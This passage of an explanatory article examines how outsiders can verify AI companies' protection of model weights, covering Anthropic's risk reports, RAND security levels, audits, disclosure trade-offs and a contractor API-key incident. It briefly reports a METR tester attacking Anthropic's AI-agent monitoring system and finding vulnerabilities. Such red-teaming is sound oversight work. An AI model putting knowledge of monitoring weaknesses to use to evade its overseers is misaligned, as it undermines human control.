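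The presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers help to willing companies. A licensing order for Anthropic's models was issued that month, but the Commerce Department soon lifted it. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights and attached security conditions to some of them, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

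### What can outsiders verify?

Outsiders can rarely check whether the controls a company describes actually work. Anthropic's February report lists ten notable controls, including a rule that only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) counts ten controls in the August report too, six of them with hidden caveats. Anthropic doesn't reveal which six, so a reader has to assume that any one of these controls more likely than not has an undisclosed weakness or exception.

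In the same report, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers who exploit chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's admission about itself is believable because it is embarrassing, but its claim about competitors is less reliable because it can't inspect their systems and looks better if they have the same problem.

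Few people outside the companies have tried to place them on RAND's scale. RAND's 2024 study considered a typical technology company rather than named AI developers. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, puts a fictional leading American developer at about SL2 in early 2026, still working toward SL3. They based this estimate on their own judgment rather than an inspection. It fits with Anthropic's exclusions, but it doesn't show whether any particular company has reached SL3 since.

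Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. It concludes that their frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Such an index can identify vague promises, but it can't test the security of the systems that store model weights.

Some outside testers do get internal access. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. This test is much better evidence than a list of controls, but it covers only the monitoring of AI agents, one of the defenses around the weights.

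Ordinary security audits also have limits. Anthropic says it has tried to align its program with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an accounting firm checks whether a company's controls worked as described over several months. The auditors can confirm that two people approved each request, but not that an intelligence agency couldn't recruit one of them.

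Anthropic has also written rules for outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, they see all or nearly all of the redacted material, and they can publish criticism. A review is required only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and redacts information a reader would need to judge the risk. Otherwise, a review happens only if Anthropic chooses to have one or the trust that helps oversee the company requests it. A separate yearly review checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

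Company reports can still reveal things nobody else would have found. Press accounts of the Claude Mythos Preview case described a contractor's access and a guessed web address. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gave a different account in August of what appears to be the same incident, saying that contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which gave access to the model for about two weeks. Anthropic says that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed any weights.

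### Publishing details or keeping them secret

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. Attackers could use them to go straight to a control that has an exception, or to target the people who approve access. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic withheld certain weaknesses in its agent monitoring to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. SB 53 allows companies to redact their published documents to protect cybersecurity. Secrecy also matters inside a company. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to share fully unredacted risk reports internally, from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees.

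However, secrecy protects weak security from criticism as well as from attack. If a company can hide every exception, its customers, its competitors and the public can't distinguish a strong two-person rule from one that administrators routinely bypass. Security engineers have long argued that a good system should remain safe when its design is public, as long as its keys stay secret. Hardware security keys meet that test, and Google has published the design of its code-approval system. The argument is weaker for temporary flaws, because publishing an exception before it is fixed helps attackers.

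Much of the information the public needs would be of little use to a thief. A company could publish which attackers it expects to stop, roughly how many people can read the weights, when outside testers last simulated an insider theft, and whether they succeeded. It could share its security configurations, the names of people with access, and unfixed flaws only with a regulator or a suitably secure reviewer. A spy might learn something from the number of people with access, but would probably have to find out who they are anyway. The number would show everyone else how many employees the company's promise leaves out.
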